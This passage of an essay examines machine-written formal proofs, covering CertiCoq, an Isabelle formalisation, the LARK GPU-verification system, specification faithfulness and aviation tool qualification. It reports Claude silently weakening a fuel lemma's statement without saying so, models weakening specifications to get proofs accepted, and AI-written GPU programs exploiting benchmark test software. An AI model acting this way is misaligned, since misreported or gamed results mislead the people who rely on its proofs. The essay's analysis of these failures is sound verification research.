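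Pressure to get proofs accepted can do more damage. Suppose 200 of the thousand programs contain a fault that the right specification would expose. In half of those cases the model repairs the code, and in the other half it weakens the specification until a proof succeeds, which produces 100 wrong statements. If 2% of the other 900 statements are also wrong, the total is 118, or the 11.8% in the last row. All thousand proofs are valid, so better checkers would not help.

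Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, shows how little a reader may have to take on trust. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers accept it. The hypothesis is short and familiar to number theorists, and the only machines involved are the ones that ran the checkers. The article first lists reasons for skepticism, including that models hallucinate and that 14 of 32 AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems turned out to be in earlier papers. These are good reasons to doubt a model's claims or its originality, but they have no bearing on whether the six programs checked the proof correctly.

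### A compiler proof in 96 hours

CertiCoq is a compiler that turns programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly, and its developers have verified a substantial part of it. One stage names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let a be g(x), then compute f(a)". *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that this stage preserves what a program computes.

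Claude could read the whole project and run Rocq on its attempts, but it could not see the state of an unfinished proof as a human user does. It began with a partial proof of about 1,200 lines that a person had abandoned months earlier, and it was soon repeating itself without making progress. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again, using a proof that human experts had written for a closely related stage as a template. She told it which case to tackle next and sometimes explained an argument in English, but Claude often worked for hours unattended.

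The new proof took about 96 hours and has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 in the template. Paraskevopoulou wrote none of it, apart from repairing two tactic calls near the end. The experts needed several months for theirs, but they also had to invent the method. Paraskevopoulou kept no record of how long she spent supervising. The report is therefore good evidence that a model can adapt a difficult proof, but weaker evidence of how much human work this saves.

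Claude made two mistakes that show what a kernel can and can't catch. In one, it assumed that certain variables in the compiled program could never coincide, and put off proving it. They could, so Claude had to handle that case separately before it could finish the proof. Rocq would not have accepted the theorem with the false assumption in it.

The kernel accepted the other mistake. Claude was also supposed to prove that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation. The usual method gives a program a limited number of steps, called fuel. If the original program runs out of fuel, the proof must show that the compiled program also runs out with some amount of fuel at least as large. But this compiler stage can reduce the number of steps a program takes. Applying one variable to another takes three steps before the stage and two after, so the compiled program may finish with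 the same amount of fuel that the original exhausted.

Claude effectively removed the words "at least as large" from the formal statement and set the amount of fuel to zero, without reporting the problem. A program with no fuel runs out immediately, so the new statement was true, easy to prove and useless. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change when the top-level theorem needed the original version. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate, which excludes a server meant to run indefinitely. Claude did produce a counterexample that explains why the usual method fails here.

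She had also noticed earlier that Claude's first version of the main theorem did not allow for arbitrary code to run afterwards, so it could not be applied to one piece of a larger program. Both corrections depended on someone who already knew what the theorem should be.

### Three weeks on unfamiliar mathematics

Dmitriy Traytel helps develop tools that connect AI models to Isabelle. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a new paper in financial mathematics as a surprise for his second cousin, Misha Shkolnikov, who had co-written it. Relative arbitrage is a precise version of beating the market. Traytel deliberately chose a subject he didn't know, and he wanted a project he could leave alone for a long time without wanting to check on it every hour.

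The more capable model, Claude Fable 5, drafted as much as its usage limits allowed, and Claude Opus 5 then continued from its notes and plans. Both used a tool that showed them Isabelle's live view of the proof, which Paraskevopoulou's set-up had lacked. Traytel's instructions were essentially a request to formalise the paper, a lot of encouragement, and occasional suggestions to search Isabelle's shared library before defining something new. After three weeks of almost continuous work, Claude had a complete proof of the paper's main theorem. It was over 100,000 lines long, although Traytel had picked the paper partly because its written proof was short.

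Isabelle's kernel has checked the proof, but the theorem's statement is complicated, and Traytel writes that he is in no position to discuss the mathematics. Somebody like Shkolnikov, with help from a person who can explain the Isabelle definitions, has to check that Claude proved the paper's result and not a similar one. This check matters more than it did for CertiCoq's lemma, because no later step uses the main theorem.

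### LARK and the code that runs AI

Learned systems also write the code that people want to verify. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a report that considers whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. That infrastructure includes the short, heavily tuned programs that do AI models' arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents prove that such a program computes the same function as a simple reference version in PyTorch, a programming library.

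Developers normally test GPU programs on sample inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that Lange and colleagues found in 2025 that some AI-written GPU programs had passed a benchmark's tests and appeared 50 to 120 times faster by exploiting the test software. Leaving out the affected tasks reduced the reported overall speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49. Tests can also miss ordinary bugs. If a 300-line program lacks one instruction that makes its threads wait for each other, one thread could overwrite data that another is still reading, but the timing on a particular GPU may always prevent this.

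LARK deals with a program in four steps:

1. A fixed translator turns the program into Lean, using definitions of each GPU instruction that were ready beforehand. It then converts the result back to text and compares this with the original, byte for byte.
2. Lean checks a proof that the program has no data races, meaning that no thread writes to a memory location while another may be using it.
3. An agent reorganises the long list of instructions into loops and larger blocks, and proves that this changes nothing.
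4. Agents prove that the reorganised program gives the same results as the PyTorch reference.

LARK, not the agents, generates the theorem from the task's list of inputs and outputs, so an agent that gets stuck can't do what Claude did to the fuel lemma. Zhang and colleagues explain that if the agent that produces a proof also writes the statement, "the statement lies inside the trust boundary, and so ...".

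They sort everything that a result depends on by the reason for accepting it:

| Status | Reason for accepting it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Lean checks a proof, or a program compares the texts | absence of data races, agreement with the reference |
| Trusted | people review or test it in advance | the model of the GPU, the Lean version of the reference, Lean itself |
| Judged | nothing checks it, so LARK's report quotes it for the reader | which exact constant a rounded number stands for |
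| Untrusted | a later proof covers it | an agent's reorganisation of the program |

The model GLM 5.3 completed proofs for ten of twelve basic tasks in two GPU languages and nine in a third. Opus 5.5 completed proofs for all five harder programs, using an average of about 107 million input tokens (word fragments) per program.

Zhang and colleagues also made 42 damaged copies of verified programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus or removing a wait instruction, and LARK rejected all of them. A sound checker can't accept a proof of a false theorem, so this mainly tests whether the theorem is strong enough to rule out such damage. IronFleet's specification failed a similar test when researchers switched off the program's protection against repeated requests and it still passed verification.

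LARK verified nine of ten programs adapted from widely used AI software and rejected the tenth because of a data race, in which one thread reads a value that another may be writing. The race is harmless because the program then discards the value, so no ordinary test would reveal it. Zhang and colleagues accept such rejections so that LARK never approves a program with a harmful race.

A person still has plenty to inspect in the trusted parts. Agents helped write the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, which has been tested on random inputs but not proved correct. Zhang and colleagues write that agents generated none of the machine model, but they credit it to "humans, agents" in their list of parts. They checked the definitions of individual instructions against real GPUs, which is better evidence than a review alone.

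The theorem also has limits. LARK treats numbers as exact, so it proves nothing about rounding or overflow, which matter a great deal in AI arithmetic. Its model gives programs unlimited memory, so a program could write outside its assigned area without violating the theorem. Nine of the ten adapted programs also differ in meaning from the originals. One no longer unpacks the compressed numbers the original was written to handle. A company that runs the original therefore can't assume the proof for the adapted version covers it.

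### Has the hard part moved to specification?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and about which model of the program. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification and benefits if customers still need experts for the part that AI can't do. But most of their evidence comes from other people's experiments, so it doesn't depend on the company's word.

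Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real and call this an excellent way to find more. But if the model read the code and wrote its own description of it in Lean, any proof is about that description. The model may have left out what happens after an error, for instance, and the proof would still succeed.

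When the team behind the benchmark SysMoBench asked Claude to describe Etcd, a widely used data store, Claude returned what was essentially a specification from the appendix of a well-known paper. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program. A developer can catch some of these errors with little effort by running the description and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results.

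Theorem statements have the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, who gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. In its Lean version, the model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the wrong answer could be proved from an impossible assumption.

In another study they cite, an agent produced graduate-level Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. If all the faithful ones compiled, about a third of the statements that compiled were unfaithful. That would make the first term in the sum of risks very large. But it would overstate the risk for finished proofs, because many unfaithful statements are false and so can't be proved.

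Tolmach and Klaus are right that the remaining difficulty lies in specification. But "moved" is slightly misleading, since specifications were already hard to write when proofs took much more work. They themselves note that seL4 took years of expert work on specification. Easier proofs have removed one obstacle and made the difficulty of specification more obvious.

### What aviation requires of a tool

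Aviation regulators have long had to decide how far to trust software that helps write or check other software. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it is fit for that use. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the requirements for five levels of qualification, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

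The level depends on what a failure of the aircraft software could cause, from catastrophe at level A to a minor problem at level D, and on what the tool could do wrong:

| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its use justifies skipping other work | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
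| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates flight-control code counts as a tool that could insert errors if its output goes straight into the aircraft. If people or other tools then verify the code as fully as DO-178C demands, the generator doesn't need to be qualified. The checking tools need qualification instead, but their requirements are much lighter. For the same reason, a SAT solver doesn't have to be trusted as long as a simpler program checks its certificates.

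The reasoning works well for a model that writes proofs. A kernel checks every step, which is more than most verification tools do, so nobody has to qualify the model. Qualifying it would be very hard, because it may give a different answer each time and its provider can replace it at any moment. The kernel does need qualification, probably at the stricter of the two levels for checking tools, since proofs are often used to justify skipping some testing.

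A model that decides whether a specification is faithful would itself need qualification, because nothing checks its judgement. Somebody would first have to say exactly what the model should detect. In a study of Verus specifications cited by Tolmach and Klaus, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. A project can use such a judge to find mistakes, but not to replace human review.

Asking so little of checking tools also tacitly assumes that the errors they look for arise independently of what the tools can detect. That is true of a tired programmer's mistakes, but a model trained to get proofs accepted may learn to make errors that the checker misses. TQL-5 mainly requires evidence that a tool does what its users need in normal operation, but the Lean kernel bugs of 2026 appeared only on inputs that no normal user would write. A checker for machine-written proofs therefore deserves stricter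 treatment than the table suggests, including deliberate attacks and a second checker.

If a model also wrote the checker, as Claude wrote con-leche, a proof that the checker is correct can replace trust in the model. People then have to read the statement of that proof and confirm that a different checker accepted it. Otherwise one mistake could affect both the checker and the evidence for it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to organising the evidence that an AI system is safe, judges formal proofs by whether they are sound, whether they cover the critical properties, whether the tools are qualified, and whether the verified model matches the real system well. These criteria correspond closely to the three terms in the sum.

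### What verification researchers now think

Many people in the field are surprised and pleased. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), published on Paraskevopoulou's blog in April, describes progress that most specialists in the field "could not have anticipated". For example, a Microsoft team used models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof.

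Paulson's *AI and Isabelle* puts the claim "Autoformalisation is solved", in quotation marks, above an account of Josef Urban's work. Urban began in November 2025, and by January he had used ChatGPT and Claude to formalise a large part of a standard topology textbook in 130,000 lines. He worked first in a system with only a minimal library, then repeated the work in HOL Light and Isabelle. A textbook is a favourable case, because its definitions are standard and thousands of readers have already checked its theorems.

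*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Galois, another verification company, reports that Claude could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert as overall "project manager". It predicts that experts might eventually become unnecessary. Traytel's three weeks suggest that they already largely are for writing proofs, since his management consisted mostly of encouragement.

The doubters rarely claim that the kernels are wrong. When Cherny announced his 16 sets of fixes, some people replied that nobody knows what such proofs verify. Tolmach and Klaus call this backlash "half right". They share the worry about unreviewed models and specifications, but they point to seL4 as evidence that people can get these right. Enthusiasts and doubters could both accept every result in this section and still disagree about how much review people will do once proofs cost almost nothing to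 produce.

In her report, Paraskevopoulou says verified software could become the norm, but she calls the silently weakened lemma the most concerning behaviour she saw. She also notes that people learn to judge machine-written proofs largely by writing proofs themselves. If models do all the writing, it may become harder to find someone who would notice that a lemma about fuel no longer includes a fuel requirement.
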